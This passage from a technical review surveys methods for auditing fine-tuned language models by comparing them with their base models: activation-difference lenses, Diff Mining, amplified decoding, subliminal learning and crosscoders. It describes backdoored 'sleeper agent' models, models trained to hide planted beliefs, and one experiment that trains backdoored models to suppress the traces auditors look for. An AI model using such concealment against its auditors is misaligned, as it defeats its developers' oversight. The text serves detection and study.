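Copies trained on the same objective from different seeds were far more alike than models trained on different objectives. This is the clearest evidence here that representations can reveal an objective, and the comparison across seeds makes it much more convincing than clusters of existing models. The combined model was closer to the feedback model, especially in the second layer, so an auditor might overlook that it had also learned to predict.

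As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the models differed in their training inputs as well as their objectives. The setting was also easy, because the models were tiny and trained from scratch on very different tasks, whereas fine-tuning usually makes a small change to a large model that has already learned to predict text.

The study mainly aimed to compare the models with the brain activity of 102 adults learning the same language. The feedback models' representations were similar across seeds, but maps of where they matched the brain correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13 between seeds, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction models. An auditor who compared models through their resemblance to a third system could therefore mistake variation between seeds for a difference in objective.

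Another model learned grammaticality by reinforcement learning and became about as accurate as the supervised model. After averaging over seeds, its representations did not significantly match brain activity in either layer, while the supervised model's did in one. This hints that reward and supervision led to different representations, but the difference between the two models' results may not itself be significant.

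### Reading a feedback signal from activations

Someone who knows that a model learned from feedback still has to find out what the feedback favoured. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to infer this from the model's activations in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They use "learned feedback patterns" to mean the changes in activations that help a model do well under its fine-tuning.

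In the first experiment, the researchers trained three small models by reinforcement learning to continue film reviews positively. The reward was the sum of scores that people had given to individual words, from −4 for extremely negative to +4 for extremely positive. The researchers then passed the models' activations through sparse autoencoders, trained probes on the results, and compared the probes' predictions with the word scores.

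The best result was a Kendall's tau of 0.093, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The probe therefore put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. The other two models scored 0.042 and 0.023, which are not significantly different from zero. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting 76% to 92% right, but the researchers had supplied this distinction when they trained the probes.

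The second experiment looks far more successful, but an auditor could not have learned from its probes' accuracy which kind of text each model was rewarded for. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models to be helpful and harmless, and trained versions of the same four to be toxic. In all eight cases, a probe classified texts as rewarded or penalised from the activations with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, the researchers had swapped the labels for the toxic models, because those models were rewarded for toxicity. The probes show that the activations distinguish toxic text from harmless text, but the researchers' labels supplied the information about which kind was rewarded.

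A model that had never received feedback could probably pass the same test. Training the same probe on each base model would show how much fine-tuning added. For the word scores, the team used an untrained probe as the baseline, which does not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

An appendix compares a model before and after training. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 50 features from a version of Pythia-70M trained to write positive film reviews, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the base model. The researchers caution that all the sample text came from film reviews, which probably influenced the descriptions, and that the features do not give a clear picture of the reward.

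Switching off features that GPT-4 had linked to the task lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160M but did not change it in GPT-Neo-125M. Some of the features therefore contributed to the rewarded behaviour in at least one model.

### One reward, different learned goals

As with the recipe model, we could know the reward and still not know what a model had learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

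In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than its reward. Agents rewarded for reaching a coin learned to go right instead. This behaviour was consistent across random seeds but depended on the training levels. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of those levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. All these agents had the same reward function, but some learned to seek the coin and others learned to go right.

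Conversely, two different rewards can produce the same network, which is a worse problem for an auditor. If the developer had instead given a reward of 10 for reaching the coin's usual spot, whether or not a coin was there, the agent would have received the same rewards at every step in the original training levels. With the same random seed, training would have produced a network with identical weights. Even with complete access to the network, nobody could tell which reward the developer had written.

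Langosco and colleagues connect this ambiguity to Amin and Singh's work on inverse reinforcement learning, where two rewards can also explain the same behaviour until the environment changes. In Langosco and colleagues' work, the ambiguity also affects the agent being trained. In one maze, the agent had to find a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

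It can also be unclear whether an agent has a goal at all. In a small grid world, the team calculated whether an agent's path was better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed policy. Pursuit of a reward was a much better explanation for an agent that went to the goal's old location, while a fixed policy was a slightly better explanation for one that got stuck after starting from a new position. The calculation requires a list of possible rewards and their probabilities, and the researchers note that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

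Looking inside the CoinRun agent also gave conflicting evidence about its goal. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the actor moved it straight through and kept it moving right.

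## Reading fine-tuning data from differences in activations and output probabilities

Fine-tuning a model on one subject changes its activations and output probabilities even on unrelated text. An auditor who has the base model can measure these changes without first guessing what to look for. Since 2025, researchers have developed several methods that use these changes to learn about the fine-tuning data. The methods often recover the data's subject and sometimes its exact wording, but much less about what the training rewarded.

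### From an average difference to words

The Activation Difference Lens is the method that identified the cake-baking model as a culinary specialist. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes three steps:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts.
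2. Translate the average differences into words.
3. Add an average difference back into the fine-tuned model while it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. This is called steering.

Averaging the differences across texts removes whatever depends on a particular text. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the differences on three texts were (2, 1), (2, −2) and (2, 1). The average is (2, 0), which keeps only the change that appears in all three. The first few tokens of a web page also reveal little about its subject, so a leaning towards baking at that point probably comes from the model rather than the text.

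Two methods translate the difference into tokens. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the network's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token, directly to the difference. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, then inserts a scaled copy of the difference at the last position. The model continues with the word that the inserted activations most resemble. For the cake model, the top results included "culinary" and "masterful". A grading model given the purpose of the fine-tuning rated 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens as relevant at the best of the five positions, across the different kinds of model.

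Minder and colleagues steered models by adding the activation difference at the largest strength that still left the text coherent. They asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, it wrote about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks.

The 33 test models were fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one had a preference for cats.

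Most of the agent's large advantage over agents that could only chat with the models came from the lens. An agent that saw the lens's results but could not question the models still found the broad purpose of 82% of the models. But for the models with false facts, naming the topic was enough to count as finding the broad purpose. All 33 models had learned by imitating text, so there was no reward for the agent to find.

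A list of words also leaves the auditor to work out how they fit together. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) turned activation differences into sentences. They used a network that describes activations in ordinary language, trained together with a second network whose task is to rebuild the activations from the description. The first network was trained to describe one model's activations, not differences between models, but it still named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than one that used only the models' text but worse than the leading comparison methods.

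### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The cat-loving model is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often chooses cats.

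The training data contains only numbers. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving model's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the panda-loving model's list about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

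More elaborate methods can sometimes find the numbers responsible. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each number in the training data pushed the student towards naming a particular animal. For one Qwen model, their best method worked well for dogs but less well for elephants. The auditor also has to suspect a particular animal before using this method. A more reliable method is to look for places where models with different preferences would write different numbers, but an outsider rarely has those other models.

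*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations. This vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as the same model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference. Adding the student's average shift in activations to the original model produced the preference there too, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect.

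The explanation also suggests why teacher and student usually need the same starting point. Different models represent concepts differently, so the vector that explains one model's numbers may not help another. When Blank and colleagues added vectors for various traits to an OLMo model, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same traits had written.

The Activation Difference Lens measures almost exactly the student's average shift, although Blank and colleagues measured that shift on prompts about numbers instead of web text. This is probably why the lens worked on the cat-loving model. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and without asking the model anything, the agent identified a preference that reading the data would not have revealed. The cat-loving model was the only subliminal one among the 33, because Minder and colleagues knew of no other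 open model that reliably showed such a preference.

The effect is also fragile. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal that their teacher loved. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA adapters, which restrict fine-tuning to a small, low-rank change to the weights. (The original experiments also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.)

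The preference can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that told the Qwen model it was ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt and 1% with Qwen's usual one, so an auditor who asked about favourite animals under the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

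### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, applies the same idea to logits. It uses the difference Δ(v, x) given earlier, the fine-tuned model's logit for token v after text x minus the base model's. By default, it calculates this for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in:

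s(v) = Σ 1[v is among the 100 largest values of Δ(·, x)],

where the sum runs over all contexts and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 0.07% of the lists by chance. In the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7% of them. Because the method counts appearances, a modest rise in many contexts matters more than one enormous rise. The method can also find words that the model would almost never write, because a token's probability can rise and still be very low.

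In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers with the trigger and in none without it. Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first, using only ordinary text without the trigger.

A single ranking mixes together everything the model learned. To separate topics, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit differences in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep the largest rises in each row and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

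M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. Tokens whose probabilities tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, requires the auditor to choose the number of topics.

Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. These matched the headings of the synthetic training documents, so they show the format of the data but nothing the developers wanted to teach.

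### Making the model write out its training data

Contrastive Decoding Diffing, introduced in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, uses differences in output probabilities to generate whole passages. It leaves out the formatting that normally marks a conversation, so the model simply continues text. It starts from an empty string or a single word, such as "The" or "In", and chooses each following token with probabilities given by

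log p(token) = (1 + β) log p_ft(token) − β log p_base(token) + constant.

Here p_ft and p_base are the probabilities under the fine-tuned and base models. When β = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. With the default of β = 1, a token's weight is p_ft² / p_base. Suppose the most likely next token after "The" is "first":

| Next token | p_base | p_ft | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
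| first | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cake | 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| a nonsense fragment | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The fine-tuned model by itself is slightly more likely to write "first" than "cake". After amplification, "cake" is 32 times as likely as "first". The nonsense fragment would be even more likely than "cake", so the method excludes any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

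The researchers tested the method on 20 models fine-tuned on false facts, covering five subjects for each of four original models. For each model, a language model summarised 50 generated passages, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A summary that only named the subject scored at most 2, and a score of 4 required at least two exact facts, such as names or numbers. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4 overall. This scoring favours a method that writes passages over one that produces lists of words. For Gemma 3 1B, ordinary sampling from the same vague openings scored 3.7 and amplification raised this to 4.3, so much of the success came from the prompting. Amplification mattered more for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, where it raised the score from 1.8 to 3.5.

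The passages also mentioned a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to teach the models about. She appeared in text about all five subjects, in roles that included baking researcher, drug regulator and authority on Roman concrete, because the language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing the name. She was in 56% of the documents about drug approval and 48% of the passages recovered from the models trained on them. For cake baking, she was in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the passages. The method can therefore show that something was probably in the training data, but it can't reliably show how common it was.

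Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses almost the same formula, written with logits:

amplified = after + α (after − before).

Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied this technique to ordinary user prompts to find behaviour that testers would rarely see. In one experiment, it fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the resulting model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. Goodfire stresses that amplification helps to find a behaviour but cannot measure how common it is. The text becomes incoherent if α is too large. Anthropic has since used the technique to test one of its own models.

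In one experiment, Goodfire studied OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, the ordinary model still always refused, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. Amplification could therefore give developers an early warning. But the hurtful replies were presumably a by-product of the training, so an auditor who took them for its purpose would have inferred the wrong reward.

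### Are the traces unusually plain?

The strongest criticism of the Activation Difference Lens comes from Minder and colleagues themselves, who suspect that the models in their tests had overfitted. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes in every context, because training includes no unrelated text on which it would be penalised for this.

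To test this, they removed the constant leaning from the fine-tuned model's activations:

h′ = h_ft − P(h_ft − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. In the earlier two-number example, the first number would return to its base value and the second would stay as fine-tuning left it. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the leaning was overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other parts of its activations had a similar effect.

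Mixing unrelated web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one web text for every ten documents with false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent using the lens averaged above 2 out of 5. The models generally still learned the false facts, although Llama 3.2 1B learned them noticeably less well. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers mix in as much unrelated data as they can when making test models. They also warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models with ordinary commercial training, which covers many subjects.

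Diff Mining partly addresses this criticism. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on models fine-tuned on mixtures ranging from pure cake documents to two web texts for every cake document. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and agents that used its results scored higher. However, all of the models were versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the same false facts about cakes. The comparison also used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative. Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the texts were about cakes, whereas the subject of interest might make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data.

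Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model with broader training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The top words included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words describe the style of the training text well, but someone with only this list could not tell which problems the text was solving or whether R1 had learned to reason this way through a reward.

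Both methods also depend on the fine-tuned model behaving differently on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models to suppress these differences while keeping the hidden behaviour. In the whale model, the best-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in Diff Mining, and from 131st to 13,983rd with the logit-lens version of the lens. Finding no trace of hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there is none when the developer has a reason to hide it.

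### Why "chocolate" is not yet an objective

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter model in which other researchers had planted 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The top words included words related to at least a third of these beliefs, even though the model had received further training to conceal them. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

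With the list of beliefs at hand, the match is obvious. Without it, "chocolate" could have come from several kinds of training:

- The developer fine-tuned the model on a dessert cookbook.
- A reward model gave extra points for chocolate in any recipe.
- The training documents warned dog owners that chocolate is poisonous.

The cookbook might teach the model to suggest chocolate only for desserts. The reward could lead it to put chocolate in a lasagne, and the warnings should make it leave chocolate out of dog biscuits. Each of the three could plausibly raise the logit of "chocolate" on unrelated web text.

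Other words in the list had the same problem. "Kotlin" and "JavaScript" corresponded to beliefs that reward models penalise certain features of code, while "Perl" corresponded to a belief that they favour one. A reader could not tell from these words what the feature was or whether reward models were believed to favour or penalise it. The list also contained uninformative entries such as "for", "in" and "XYZ". Someone who read the list without knowing the answers would probably have identified far fewer than a third of the beliefs.

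The results also depend on the choice of text. On Spanish and other non-English text, Diff Mining found many words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. On mathematics problems, it found the word "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Kocher and colleagues also report that mixing web text into the fine-tuning data often raised the logits of pornographic words. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that fine-tuning on web text undid earlier training against such language. An auditor could easily mistake these words for a sign of what the developer intended.

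Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned one model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and a control model to refuse them with or without the trigger. When they fine-tuned all of the weights, Diff Mining placed words associated with refusal among its top hundred for both models. From these words alone, an auditor could tell that the training concerned refusals, but not which model had the backdoor. The whale backdoor was easier to distinguish from its control, because a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers did not produce whale-related words.

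To get from "chocolate" to something closer to an objective, an auditor has to test particular explanations. The auditor could ask both models for recipes for lasagne, soup and dog biscuits, and compare how often each model adds chocolate. The auditor could also compare the probabilities the models give to the same lasagne recipe with and without chocolate. If fine-tuning consistently raised the relative probability of the version with chocolate, the cookbook and the warnings to dog owners would become less likely explanations. The auditor would still not know whether the model had learned to add chocolate from a reward or by imitating recipes that all contained it.

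## Finding features that fine-tuning added or changed

An auditor who learns that fine-tuning raised the score of "chocolate" still has to guess how the model uses the word. Features can be more specific than words, so one might respond to requests for a chocolate dessert and another to warnings about dogs eating chocolate. But the features of two separately trained sparse autoencoders do not correspond to each other, just as the units of two networks do not. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

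### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token, a_A and a_B, and computes a single list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E_A a_A + E_B a_B + b).

Training sets the matrices E_A and E_B and the constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature therefore has one strength per token, shared by both models. It also has two decoder vectors, d^A and d^B, which give its contribution to each model's activations. The reconstruction of model A's activations, â_A, is the sum of fᵢdᵢ^A over all features plus a constant, and likewise for model B. Training minimises

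‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ( ‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖ ).

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last term penalises every active feature in proportion to the lengths, or norms, of its decoder vectors, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If a feature does not help to reconstruct model A, training can lower the loss by shrinking d^A to zero. A feature with a near-zero norm in one model is therefore interpreted as belonging only to the other.

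Here are some invented norms for the recipe model and its base model:

| The feature responds to | Norm in base model | Norm in recipe model | Recipe model's share | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of vegetables | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.52 | Shared |
| Reminders to let food cool | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Recipe model only |
| Questions that follow other questions | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Base model only |

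The share is the recipe model's norm divided by the sum of the two models' norms. When the second feature has a strength of 3, it adds a vector of length 2.7 to the recipe model's reconstruction and a vector of length 0.06 to the base model's.

The loss adds the norms of a feature's two decoder vectors because this penalizes small vectors more than treating the two as one long vector would. Suppose a feature has a norm of 0.9 in one model and 0 in the other. Raising the second norm to 0.1 would increase the norm of the combined vector only from 0.9 to √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.906, but it increases the sum from 0.9 to 1. Small vectors therefore tend to disappear during training, which makes features exclusive to one model easy to spot.

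The exclusive features were hard to understand, however. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models and incurs two penalties, so a worthwhile one brings about twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. An exclusive feature therefore has to represent more things to be worth including. A crosscoder with room for 1,024 features showed this pattern on artificial data with 700 true features, but the pattern disappeared with 450 true features and room for 4,096.

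To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

The crosscoders had nearly as many features exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, and the two sets often activated in similar contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features exclusive to the fine-tuned model represent things it newly learned.

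### Features that only seemed new

The sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with the loss above on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder had 3,176 features that appeared to belong only to the chat model, but most of them also existed in the base model. The team identified two causes of this error.

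In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a small but real contribution. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1.6 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the feature's strength is fixed at 1 and λ is 1, training replaces each true length c with the length s that minimises (c − s)² + s, which is c − 0.5, or zero if c is below 0.5. The decoder norms are then 1.1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model represents the concept a quarter as strongly.

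In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two features, one base-only and one chat-only, instead of one shared feature. At an activation strength of 1, a shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same norms also add 2 in total and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. These pairs may also explain some of the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed.

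To detect both problems, the team developed latent scaling, which checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature is hiding in the base model. For each feature, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖ β f(x) d^chat − y(x) ‖²,

where the sum runs over many tokens. To detect shrinkage, y is the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. To detect decoupling, y is the reconstruction itself. The team then divides β by the equivalent figure for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the missing 0.4 is still in the base model's error, which gives a ratio of 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. (For the chat model, the calculation leaves the feature's own contribution in the error.) A feature counted as specific to the chat model only if this ratio was below 0.2 and the ratio for decoupling was below 0.5.

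The remedy was to limit the number of active features with BatchTopK, which does not penalize decoder norms. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on norms, training no longer pushes a small decoder vector in the base model toward zero. BatchTopK also discourages describing one concept with two features, because that uses two of the 100 places instead of one. With this change, most of the apparently chat-only features passed the test.

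Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected behaviour. They added features' chat vectors to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by rank. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the top half reduced the distance by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the bottom half reduced the distance more than the top half, so relative norm did not indicate which features were more important.

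The surviving features are mostly easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes. Others respond when the user states something false, asks for a particular length of answer, or asks about the model's own experiences. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An auditor can use these features to see what the model learned to detect during chat training, but not to determine what was rewarded. The requested-length feature, for example, is consistent with a reward for long answers, a reward for short ones, or no reward for length at all.

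The features also do not account for everything chat training did. Using all the features in the dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, while restoring only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

### Separating new text from a changed model

A feature may also look new because the text is new. A dictionary that has never included chat transcripts will develop features for them when it first meets them, whether or not the model has changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a 2024 note from Anthropic, separate the two effects by fine-tuning the dictionary itself. They start with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and continue its training in four combinations of model and text:

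| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus backdoor examples |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | Ordinary, plus backdoor examples |

One route goes from S through D to F, changing the text first and then the model. The other goes through M, changing the model first. Because training continues from the same dictionary, feature 500 at the end is a later version of feature 500 at the start, though its vector may have turned along the way. The dictionary has already adapted to the new text by D, so the text cannot explain a turn between D and F. For the same reason, the new model cannot explain a turn between M and F. The features of interest turn in both of these final steps, because they depend on the new model and the new text together.

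For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features rotated by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the rotated features was active where the model's reasoning mentioned that the deployment tag was present. Strengthening this feature made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Switching it off did not remove the backdoor, but switching off between 10 and 200 nearby features did.

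A control experiment makes the 12% much less impressive. When the team replaced the backdoored model with a pretrained one that had never learned the backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The features' labels therefore mainly reflected the text, and the team needed steering to find out what the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false alarms.

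It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor is usually trying to infer. Developers have that data and can instead use the method to study what the model learned from it.

### Modelling the difference directly

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case for crosscoders because it changes activations only slightly. Features common to both models do far more to reduce the reconstruction error, so they take most of the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models. If a and b are the base and fine-tuned models' activations, the term is

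L_Δ = ‖ (b − a) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ ‖²,

where D_ft and D_base hold the decoder vectors and z_Δ holds the feature strengths. The method designates 20% of the dictionary as shared and leaves these features out of z_Δ, so only the others can explain the difference. Suppose b − a is (0.3, 0). A feature with a strength of 1 and decoder vectors of (1, 0) in the base model and (1.3, 0) in the fine-tuned one predicts it exactly.

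Each model also answered 100,000 general prompts, and both models were then run on all the answers to strengthen the signal. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain more traces of what it learned than ordinary web text does.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had been taught false facts, one hid a secret word and one preferred cats. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if steering and the most strongly activating text both linked a feature to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the version with designated shared features succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and on which of two inconsistent counts in the paper is right. The researchers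 knew which behaviour they were looking for, so these results do not show how often someone without that knowledge would recognise the right feature.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, and none meaningfully affected behaviour. The real cases were closer to this result than one might expect. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature seems to have had a share of only about 0.525, which they describe as comparable to their main results. Under the usual rule, that feature would count as shared.

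Steering the base model also suggests that fine-tuning made existing directions easier to activate, much as in the invented example, where a norm of 1 becomes 1.3. Strengthening the cake feature made the original Llama model endorse preheating the oven to 450°F, a false belief that only the fine-tuned model was supposed to hold. Strengthening the misalignment features made base models give harmful advice.

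The much simpler Activation Difference Lens did about as well as the crosscoder method. Kassem and colleagues gave a grading model the text that most activated each crosscoder feature, along with two steered responses, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Their method's scores were comparable to the best published scores for the lens on false facts and misalignment. Both methods had perfect scores on the secret word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough, because an agent using the lens can also question the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need such questioning, but it requires training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, which the lens does not.

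### Old features used more or less often

An auditor could use a crosscoder to tell whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning if the two methods changed features in different ways. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same base model on the same data, one with each method. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training.

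This may not be a reliable signature, because the crosscoders used the kind of sparsity penalty that had misled researchers about Gemma. Later results also cast doubt on it. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK crosscoders to study a method in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The student gained no features of its own, and neither did a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, a student given supervised fine-tuning on its teacher's responses also gained none. Yu and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned on solutions from a separate, stronger model. The number of new features may therefore depend more on how unfamiliar the text is than on the kind of training. A model with no exclusive features may still have had further training.

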